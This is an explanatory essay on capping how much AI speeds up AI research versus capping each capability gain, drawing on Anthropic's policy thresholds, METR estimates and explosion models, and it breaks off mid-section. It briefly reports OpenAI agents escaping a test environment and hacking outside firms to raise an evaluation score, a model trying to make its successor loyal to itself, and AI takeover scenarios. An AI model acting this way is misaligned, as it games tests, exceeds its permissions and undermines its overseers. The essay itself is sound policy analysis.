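# Limiting how much AI speeds up AI research, instead of how large each capability gain may be

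## The proposal and the terms it needs

AI companies use their models to build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and, increasingly, suggest which experiments to run. If this goes far enough, an AI system could design and train its successor with little human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Some people want to limit this process before it gets that far.

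One possible rule would cap the *capability gain*, which is the size of the improvement from one model to the next, however long it took. The alternative is to cap the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. A cap of 2, for example, would let a company make as much progress in one year as it would make in two without AI help, but no more.

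### How AI helps to build AI

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It sorts the work of AI research by the two main jobs in an AI company. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch the runs for crashes, look for bugs and assemble data. AI was most useful for the engineers' tasks. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

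Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest figures from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

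Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic now trains its real models 52 times faster.

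People have kept the job of choosing what to try next longer than any other part of the research. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone wrong and taken a detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

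The workshop participants had two main worries about letting AI speed up AI research without a limit. As AI does more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it. And as research speeds up, everyone from the company's own staff to legislators has less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, give two examples of the second worry. Defences against engineered viruses may take longer to build than the AI that helps to design the viruses, and a company's methods for monitoring its models may fall behind the models themselves. A company that improves its internal models quickly could also end up with far better AI than anyone outside has, and the power that comes with it.

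How much acceleration to expect is disputed. Some of the participants whom Toner and colleagues describe expected rapid progress towards full automation, while others expected a plateau. New data may not settle the dispute, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. The participants broadly agreed that an explosive scenario is possible and worth preparing for.

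### Capping the step or capping the speed

A simple identity connects the two candidate limits:

rate of progress = size of a step × steps per year

Suppose a developer releases two models a year, each two doublings better than the last on some agreed scale, for a rate of four doublings a year. Counting in doublings lets the steps add up. If AI help triples the rate to twelve, the developer might still release two models a year, each six doublings better than the last, or it might release six models of the old step size. A cap of two doublings per step blocks the two large releases but permits the six small ones, although both schedules produce the same progress over the year. A cap of 2 on the progress multiplier allows eight doublings a year, twice the original rate, and so rules out both schedules.

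Conversely, a developer can break the cap on steps without any speedup from AI. If it works for eighteen months at its old, unassisted pace and then releases everything at once, it produces a step of six doublings while its progress multiplier stays at 1.

In Fist and Khan's example, the danger comes from many capability jumps of a fixed size, none larger than one the world has already absorbed. Claude Mythos was a large jump in AI's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and its release alarmed government and industry. If automated research speeds up progress enough, they write, jumps of that size might come every week or every day.

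The multiplier is a ratio, so capping it does not quite cap the speed of progress. A company that doubles its human research staff can progress faster without changing its multiplier. The multiplier also does not measure how far progress will go. In an example from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people, the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year when the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but it might do so only five to ten times before research runs into diminishing returns and physical limits, the same ones that human researchers would have reached after five to ten years. A *speed limit*, in the broad sense, can therefore be a ceiling on either the rate of progress itself or the multiplier.

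### Faster than what, and progress in what

Every multiplier needs a *baseline*, the rate of progress without significant AI help. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario, defines its baseline with a thought experiment. It compares the leading AI project with the same project under a ban on using any AI from after 2024 to improve its algorithms. Neither version may add much computing power. If the project under the ban needs five weeks to make the progress the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

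This is the right comparison in principle, but nobody can observe how fast the project would have gone under the ban. A practical substitute is the pace of a past period, which can at least be measured. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses the pace of 2020 to 2023 as the baseline. A company may now be faster for reasons unrelated to AI, so Davidson asks for a separate judgement that AI is plausibly the cause.

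The *software multiplier* applies only to *software progress*, which comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. Researchers often express this progress as the fall in computing power needed for a given result. In Davidson's example, a company's training requirements used to halve every twelve months but halve every four months with AI help, so its software multiplier is 3. With three halvings a year, the same result needs an eighth of the original computing power after twelve months, instead of half.

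The multiplier in *AI 2027* is also a software multiplier. In its early 2026 chapter, a fictional company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, which is a multiplier of 1.5. This figure covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run.

Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. *Effective compute* combines this growth with software progress in a single measure. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in a small forecasting survey and gives the example of a new model that used twice the computing power of the old one, with algorithms that needed only half as much for the same performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold. More exactly, the growth is the factor by which a team with about three months to adapt would have had to increase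 computing power to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. The definition depends on knowing when two models perform equally well, which is hard to judge when their abilities differ widely.

The *overall multiplier* applies to AI capabilities as a whole, including the gains from more computing power. It is usually smaller than the software multiplier, because AI that writes better algorithms does not by itself make chip factories produce more. Kokotajlo and colleagues put algorithms at about half of current AI progress. Take that share, let the software multiplier be 3, and let computing power keep growing at its old pace:

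overall multiplier = (½ × 3) + (½ × 1) = 2

AI progress going "three times faster" can mean different things. Davidson's threefold speedup is in software alone. METR asked its forecasters about a threefold speedup in effective compute, defined as at least one two-year period before 2029 with as much growth as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. With the same half-and-half split and no change in the growth of computing power, that would take a software multiplier of 5. A rule that used the number 3 would therefore be ambiguous unless it specified the kind of progress.

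The last term, *labour speedup*, is the easiest to mistake for the multiplier. It is how many times more research work people get done with AI help. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Taken at face value, that is a labour speedup of 4, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

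Research progress depends on more than labour. A ten-week project might consist of five weeks of coding followed by five weeks of waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five weeks, so progress is slightly less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much the whole can speed up. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of all the new code became a bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human coders. They assume it speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but their best guess for the resulting software multiplier is only 5.

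### From forecasts to the open letter

The idea of monitoring this number for safety is slightly older than its name. Davidson's note, published on 24 March 2025 as a rough draft for discussion, proposed that companies treat a large enough acceleration of software progress as a dangerous capability and pause at early signs of it unless they had protections in place. The name "AI R&D progress multiplier" comes from the *AI 2027* forecasts of April 2025, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland used the multiplier as a forecasting input, to convert the years that research would take people into calendar time. They assigned a value to each stage of AI ability: 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers, and eventually 2,000 for superintelligence. They say these values rest heavily on intuition.

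By the summer of 2026, AI developers themselves were discussing the pace of development. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it expected to use that option if its rivals verifiably did the same. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

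A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, and Willison, who writes a widely read weblog on AI, soon counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

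The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the means to slow AI development later. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signatories did not call for a change of pace now. They also did not say what pacing would consist of. The word usually means deliberately moderating the speed of automated AI development, but the Institute for Progress complains, fairly, that it could cover many different policies. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed early account of what pacing could involve. Its four options are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, a restriction on which models may help with research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. The group also produced *AI 2027* and knows the multiplier on AI research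 speed as well as anyone, but none of its options caps that multiplier directly.

Most people who use the multiplier use it to forecast or as a warning sign, and few propose it as a legal cap. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, treats a sufficient acceleration of AI progress as a threshold for stronger safeguards. Fist and Khan mention research "above a certain speed" as one thing that pacing might cover, but only in a list of open questions. Davidson comes closest to proposing a cap. The protections in his note include a "speed limit", under which a company would work out how fast it could safely advance its overall capabilities and commit to going no faster. This limit would be voluntary and would apply to the rate of progress itself. He gives it lower priority than security or outside oversight, and would let a company exceed it to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious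 competitor.

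## Whether speed is more dangerous than the size of a gain

A cap on the progress multiplier makes sense only if fast progress is itself dangerous, or is closely correlated with whatever is. The argument that speed is dangerous has four steps. AI does harm when its abilities get ahead of the tests, oversight and defences that people have in place. Those protections take calendar time to build. Small improvements in quick succession can leave too little time for this, just as one big improvement can. And once AI does much of the research, progress may keep accelerating by itself.

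### Getting ahead of the safeguards

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the idea of getting ahead as a subtraction:

gap = AI capability − ability to control it

If capability grows faster than control for a while, the gap between them widens, even if each model improves only smoothly on the last. Someone could therefore worry about speed without believing in sudden leaps. But the gap may still be small, and it may stop widening before it becomes dangerous. Comparing capability with control this way also assumes that both can be measured on one scale, and nobody has such a scale.

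Some people who build these systems think control is already too weak for the current pace. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

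Control can fall behind when technology speeds up but people don't think or negotiate any faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates this with a thought experiment that compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If people also thought and negotiated ten times faster, only the dates would change. A fairer version of the experiment represents people's relative slowness by keeping the century at its real length and letting everyone be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the missile crisis, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

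MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would struggle to make decisions quickly enough to keep up with fast progress. They do not claim that fast progress is worse overall, since it would also bring benefits sooner.

Davidson expects several ordinary safeguards inside an AI company to fail when progress is fast. Staff would have to repeat safety tests more often and get outside approval more quickly. They would have less time to explore each model and discover by chance a risk that nobody was testing for. An employee who saw the company breaking its own safety policy might not have time to speak up.

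Delays are longer outside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years. Workers who lose their jobs also need time to retrain, and hurried governments may adopt rules that are too broad or that nobody can enforce. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Faster progress makes this dilemma worse if evidence about harm keeps arriving at the same pace as before.

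### Three labs and two caps

Suppose a rule limits each new model's gain over the last one to six months of baseline progress, meaning the progress researchers would make in that time without AI help.

Lab A takes a full six-month step every six months, so its multiplier is 1. Lab B takes the same step every six weeks, so its multiplier is about 4.3 (26 weeks ÷ 6 weeks). Lab C works for 24 months at the baseline pace and then produces a single model 24 months ahead of its last one, so its multiplier is also 1. The table compares this rule with a cap of 2 on the multiplier.

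| Lab | Baseline progress per model | Time between models | Multiplier | Baseline progress after two years | Six-month cap on each step | Cap of 2 on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 2 years | allows it | allows it |
| B | 6 months | 6 weeks | about 4.3 | about 8.5 years | allows it | blocks it |
| C | 24 months | 24 months | 1 | 2 years | blocks it | allows it |

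Lab B never produces a surprising model, but after 17 small steps it is far ahead of the other two labs. If a thorough safety evaluation takes three months, Lab B has built two newer models by the time the evaluators finish evaluating the first.

Lab C reaches the same capability level as Lab A at the same time, but tests of its previous model reveal little about the new one. The new model therefore surprises outsiders, and it also surprises Lab C's own staff unless they privately trained and tested intermediate models.

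A cap on the multiplier also guarantees some time. If a dangerous ability lies a certain number of baseline years away, then:

shortest time until it arrives = baseline years away ÷ highest permitted multiplier

If a danger is six years away at the baseline pace of research, capping the speedup at 2 keeps it at least three years away. At a multiplier of 10, it could arrive in about seven months. The cap of six months of baseline progress per model doesn't guarantee any such delay, because six years is twelve steps, and a lab that took one step a week would finish in twelve weeks.

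Nobody knows how far away a given danger is, but whatever the distance, a cap of 2 leaves people at least half the time they would have had without AI help. This guarantee depends on which multiplier the rule caps. If it caps only the software multiplier at 2, the half-and-half split used earlier gives an overall multiplier of 1.5, and the six baseline years take four. They take less if the growth of computing power speeds up as well. The wait also shortens if the baseline rises over time, for example because companies hire more researchers.

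### When research feeds on itself

Lab B's multiplier was constant. It would be more worrying if the multiplier kept rising because each improvement in AI made the next one quicker to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this process with a toy model.

Imagine one AI system that does research on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has learned enough to double its own efficiency, so the same chips can now run two copies. The easy discoveries come first, so the next doubling takes more papers. How many more decides what happens:

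- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. The workforce grows, but the problems get harder faster than it grows, and progress fizzles out.
- If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each one takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time approaches eight months however many doublings there are.

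Taken literally, the second case gives infinite progress within eight months, so some physical limit would have to end it. The dividing line is a doubling in the number of papers, where progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

Researchers summarise this contest with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Above 1, the returns to research outweigh its growing difficulty and progress accelerates, which is the condition for a *software intelligence explosion*. Below 1, diminishing returns win. In the simplest version of the model:

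length of the next doubling = length of the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. With r at 3, each takes about 63% as long as the last, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

Every step in this model is the same size and only the time between steps shrinks, so a cap on the size of a gain would never apply, however fast the doublings came. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument needs no sudden jumps in ability. They also point out that an r of exactly 1 would be an odd coincidence, but that people could deliberately hold progress to a steady exponential. People might do this clumsily, restricting progress when it felt too fast and easing the restrictions when it felt slow, as governments did with COVID lockdowns. Or they might write a policy that aims for constant growth, which would be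 close to a cap on the multiplier.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes its main evidence about r from Ho and Whitfill's analysis of historical data from three subfields of AI, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

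Those assumptions are very uncertain, and other estimates are less favourable to an explosion. The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. They expect any acceleration to be temporary, with growth slowing and then levelling off in an S-curve.

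Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, builds a simulation from such guesses. The simulation holds computing power constant and starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress will then happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress will. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

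Their simulation also shows why the initial boost from full automation matters, as well as r. They estimate that this boost, before any feedback, multiplies the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Even if r were below 1 and the pace fell from then on, a company could spend months far above any modest cap. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples of a fizzle, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, starting from AI that is already extremely capable.

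### If the acceleration stays small

Several things could keep the feedback loop weak. Chan, Winter and colleagues find the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative, the limited data suggest that no software intelligence explosion can happen, but nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Training runs can also take three months or more, which may limit the pace of progress even if research gets cleverer. Extra researchers, human or artificial, also get in each other's way when they work in parallel.

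Some research tasks may resist automation too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI research can improve AI research. A capability improvement lets AI do more kinds of research task, while an efficiency improvement gets more work out of the same chips on tasks AI can already do. Efficiency improvements alone eventually stall, because progress has to wait for the tasks AI cannot do. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants went further and suggested that people will keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress could then be very fast with people still central to it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond about a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

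In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), how soon the feedback from AI improvements to faster AI research becomes visible depends on its strength, the growing difficulty of research, and the delay before an improvement speeds up research. A strong feedback loop with a long delay could therefore look weak for some time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also expects frictions to eventually turn growth into an S-curve, but says that the point at which they take hold is unknown.

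Doubt that AI will speed up research is a good argument against urgency, but a poor one against a cap on the speedup. If a company's multiplier never passes 1.5, a cap of 2 only requires it to measure the multiplier. The Institute for Progress hopes for a compromise of this kind, since people who disagree about whether acceleration will happen may still agree on a threshold that matters only if it does. A cap on the size of a gain, however, would constrain a developer like Lab C even if AI never sped up research.

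### Dangers that arrive at normal speed

Lab C is a counterexample to the view that only speed matters. How serious a counterexample it is depends on whether danger builds up gradually or begins at a threshold. Only a few months of progress may separate a model that almost enables a novice to make a dangerous virus from one that does. If safeguards against misuse are not ready, crossing that threshold is dangerous even at a multiplier of 1, where AI does not speed up research at all.

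A cap on the size of each capability gain does not prevent models from reaching a dangerous level of capability either. But it limits how far the first dangerous model can exceed that level, and it gives testers a better chance of noticing when models are getting close.

Claude Mythos may be a real case, because its hacking ability jumped and it is not clear that AI progress in general had sped up at the time. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If Epoch AI was right, a cap on the multiplier would not have stopped Mythos.

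Slower progress still reaches the same capabilities eventually, so three years of warning is better than seven months only if somebody uses the time. The AI Futures Project calls pace "an imperfect proxy" for what people care about, and gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company mainly needs to withdraw the model and wait until it has a remedy. In the group's purely illustrative numbers, a full-speed run from automated coding to AI that outclasses top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on assessed risk lowers that to about 40%, which is still a large risk after a successful slowdown.

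It also matters when the extra time comes. The AI Futures Project wants most of it to come late, when the risk is higher and AI systems can do more useful safety research. It objects to limiting research to a constant share of a company's computing power because most of the extra time would then come early, when models are weaker.

A cap on the multiplier does better on this point. While AI help is weak, the multiplier stays under the cap and nothing changes. Once a company could progress at ten times the baseline rate, a cap of 2 slows it by a factor of five. Davidson thinks that even a threefold speedup in software progress would probably require AI that can automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks. If so, the cap takes effect at about the time caution is most valuable. A developer that holds back could still build up unused chips and ideas, and use them to progress quickly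 when the limit ends.

### If safety research speeds up too

A deeper objection is that AI may also speed up protective work. If it made capability research and all protective work five times faster, each level of capability would arrive sooner, but with protections as advanced as they would have been without AI. The ratio between the two speeds would then matter more than either speed alone. A cap on AI-assisted research could do harm if it slowed safety work more than capability research.

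AI could also help safety research, oversight and defence keep up with faster AI research. The Institute for Progress reports that in one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. In hacking, attack and defence both happen largely on computers, so AI might speed them up equally.

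But safety is harder to measure than capability, and work is hard to automate when nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. An AI system that has learned to hide its misbehaviour may look safer than before. Faster research also produces more code and experiments for people to check.

Many protections also depend on the physical world. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Suppose that designing a new virus takes twelve months, and that a vaccine takes six months to design and six to make and distribute. If AI speeds up design tenfold, the virus takes about five weeks, but the vaccine still takes more than six and a half months.

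So the objection is strongest for protections that consist of software or computer research, and weak for those that depend on factories or legislatures. It is unclear how far it applies to AI safety research itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on questions such as whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and they recommend that companies start tracking this.

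If the ratio is what matters, a rule could aim at it directly. Davidson suggests that a company might commit to using, say, more than twice as much computing power to run AI systems on alignment as on improving capabilities. He is less sure of this than of any other measure he proposes, partly because it may be hard to tell the two kinds of work apart.

### What forecasters expect from faster progress

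There is no past case of AI-driven acceleration to study, so researchers have asked forecasters. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study with 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They asked about the threefold speedup in effective compute described earlier, in which six years of growth happen in two years, before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

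The two groups' medians moved closer together, to 20.5% and 18%, when they were asked to assume that AI would outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, which covered disasters on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. The superforecasters doubted that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause such upheaval, because they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent it.

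Basing a rule on the answers of 18 people would be unwise, especially when some of those answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts also mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, so their answers may be about what AI could do by then, regardless of how fast it got there.

A newer survey has the same weakness. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. But in the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one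 it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical work. The fivefold difference therefore combines the effect of speed with the effect of much more powerful AI. A better question would describe the same AI system in both scenarios and change only the year it appears.

### Which cap fits which danger

The forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* argues that a method of slowing AI should match how the harm comes about. By that standard, a cap on how much AI speeds up AI research suits dangers that accumulate while people are still preparing for them. It is the better choice when a defence needs a roughly known amount of calendar time, such as the months it takes to make a vaccine. Unlike a cap on the size of each gain, it also restrains a feedback loop made of small steps.

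A cap on the size of a gain is better when the main worry is a single model crossing a dangerous capability threshold. It helps testers who use results from the last model to predict the next, and it works even when AI is not speeding up research.

There is a good case for limiting both speed and the size of each gain once AI has begun to speed up research and nobody knows which capability levels are dangerous. If each step is limited to six months of baseline progress and AI can at most double the pace of research, full-sized steps must be at least three months apart on average. These limits would block Lab B and Lab C but not Lab A. Evaluators would get a model similar to the last one and some time to examine it.

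Neither a cap on speed nor a cap on the size of each gain is enough to guard against an ability that would be intolerable whenever it arrived. A rule against such an ability would have to stop development before it reached that ability, regardless of the speed or the size of the steps.

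## Writing the definition into a rule

A rule that limits the progress multiplier has to specify what counts as progress, the baseline for comparison, the measurement period, and how much of the speedup AI must have caused. Each choice changes the number a company would report. Anthropic made all four choices in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's threshold triggers stronger safeguards and does not cap progress, but a cap could use the same wording.

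### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the threshold for automated AI research is reached if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

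Testing only for full replacement would not be enough. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for a substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation.

For a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must judge that four things are true:

- It observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
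- That rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

### Progress in what

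Anthropic's threshold is an overall multiplier of 2, because it covers capabilities as a whole. A footnote to the policy gives an example. Suppose that in a baseline year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling a baseline rate of ninefold growth a year would require effective compute to grow 81-fold in a year, because growth compounds (9 × 9). Growing 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

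Anthropic's example ends there, but one more step gives the software multiplier. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve by the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is three years of ordinary software progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, so the software multiplier is 3.

The software multiplier needed depends on how fast computing power grows. If that growth also rises to ninefold a year, algorithms need to improve only ninefold, and a multiplier of 2 is enough. If computing power stops growing, algorithms have to improve 81-fold, and the multiplier must be 4.

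Capping the software multiplier at 2 is therefore a different rule from capping the overall multiplier at 2. With computing power growing threefold, the software cap allows 27-fold growth in effective compute and the overall cap allows 81-fold. But the software cap doesn't limit computing power. If that grew 27-fold in a year while algorithms improved ninefold, the company would comply with the software cap and still progress at 2.5 times the baseline rate. The software multiplier is better for limiting what AI contributes to research, but the overall multiplier matters more if the aim is to give people outside the company time to prepare.

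Anthropic also had to rule out labour speedup. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and that it meant progress in capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) therefore warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

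The two readings give very different results. In the earlier ten-week project, which is half coding, doubling the coding speed cuts the total to seven and a half weeks, for a software multiplier of about 1.3. With software making up half of AI progress, the overall multiplier is less than 1.2, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.5. Under the productivity reading, however, Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold in March if its staff were right that they produced four times as much with AI.

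The rule must also specify which models and which tasks count. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from an index of benchmark scores was 1.9, but fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that adding Anthropic's recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

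A cap should count internal models, because they are the ones most likely to be doing the research and a company could otherwise stay under the limit by delaying releases. Choosing the tasks is harder. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on more complex real-world work may move at a different speed.

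### Faster than which baseline

Anthropic has used three baselines in 2026. Version 3.0 used a fixed past period, 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 replaced it with the rate that Anthropic would expect today without significant AI help. Version 3.4 kept that estimate and added the fastest extended rate that Anthropic had observed without such help. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both, so the higher one decides:

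rate needed = 2 × the higher of the two baselines

The table shows how much this matters, using invented rates in doublings of effective compute per year.

| What has changed | Fastest past rate without AI help | Estimated rate today without AI help | Actual rate | Multiple of the past rate | Multiple of today's rate without AI | Double both baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of AI help | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | yes |
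| AI help has grown, but growth in computing power has slowed | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | no |
| AI help has grown, and so have staff and computing power | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 | no |

Anthropic changed its wording in July because of cases like slower growth in computing power. In such a case, AI could double the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise be, yet progress would be no faster than it used to be. Version 3.1 would have counted this as a doubling. Anthropic decided that it should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue.

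This is reasonable for a warning sign, and for someone who cares only about how soon dangerous abilities arrive. But it is a weakness in a cap on the multiplier. The company in this example depends on AI for half of its progress, and it could suddenly move much faster than before if its chip supply recovers. A rule meant to limit AI's contribution should use the estimate of today's rate without AI.

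A drafter who uses a fixed past period instead still has to choose its dates. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident AI did not cause its 2025 speedup. If that is right, the baseline should include the faster 2025 rate, which makes the baseline harder to double. Suppose a company made four doublings a year until 2024, five in 2025 and nine a year now. Its multiplier is 2.25 against the earlier period but only 1.8 against 2025. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Davidson's baseline ends in 2023.

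"Without significant AI help" leaves the choice of dates to whoever applies the rule. A legal cap would do better to name the dates.

### Over what period

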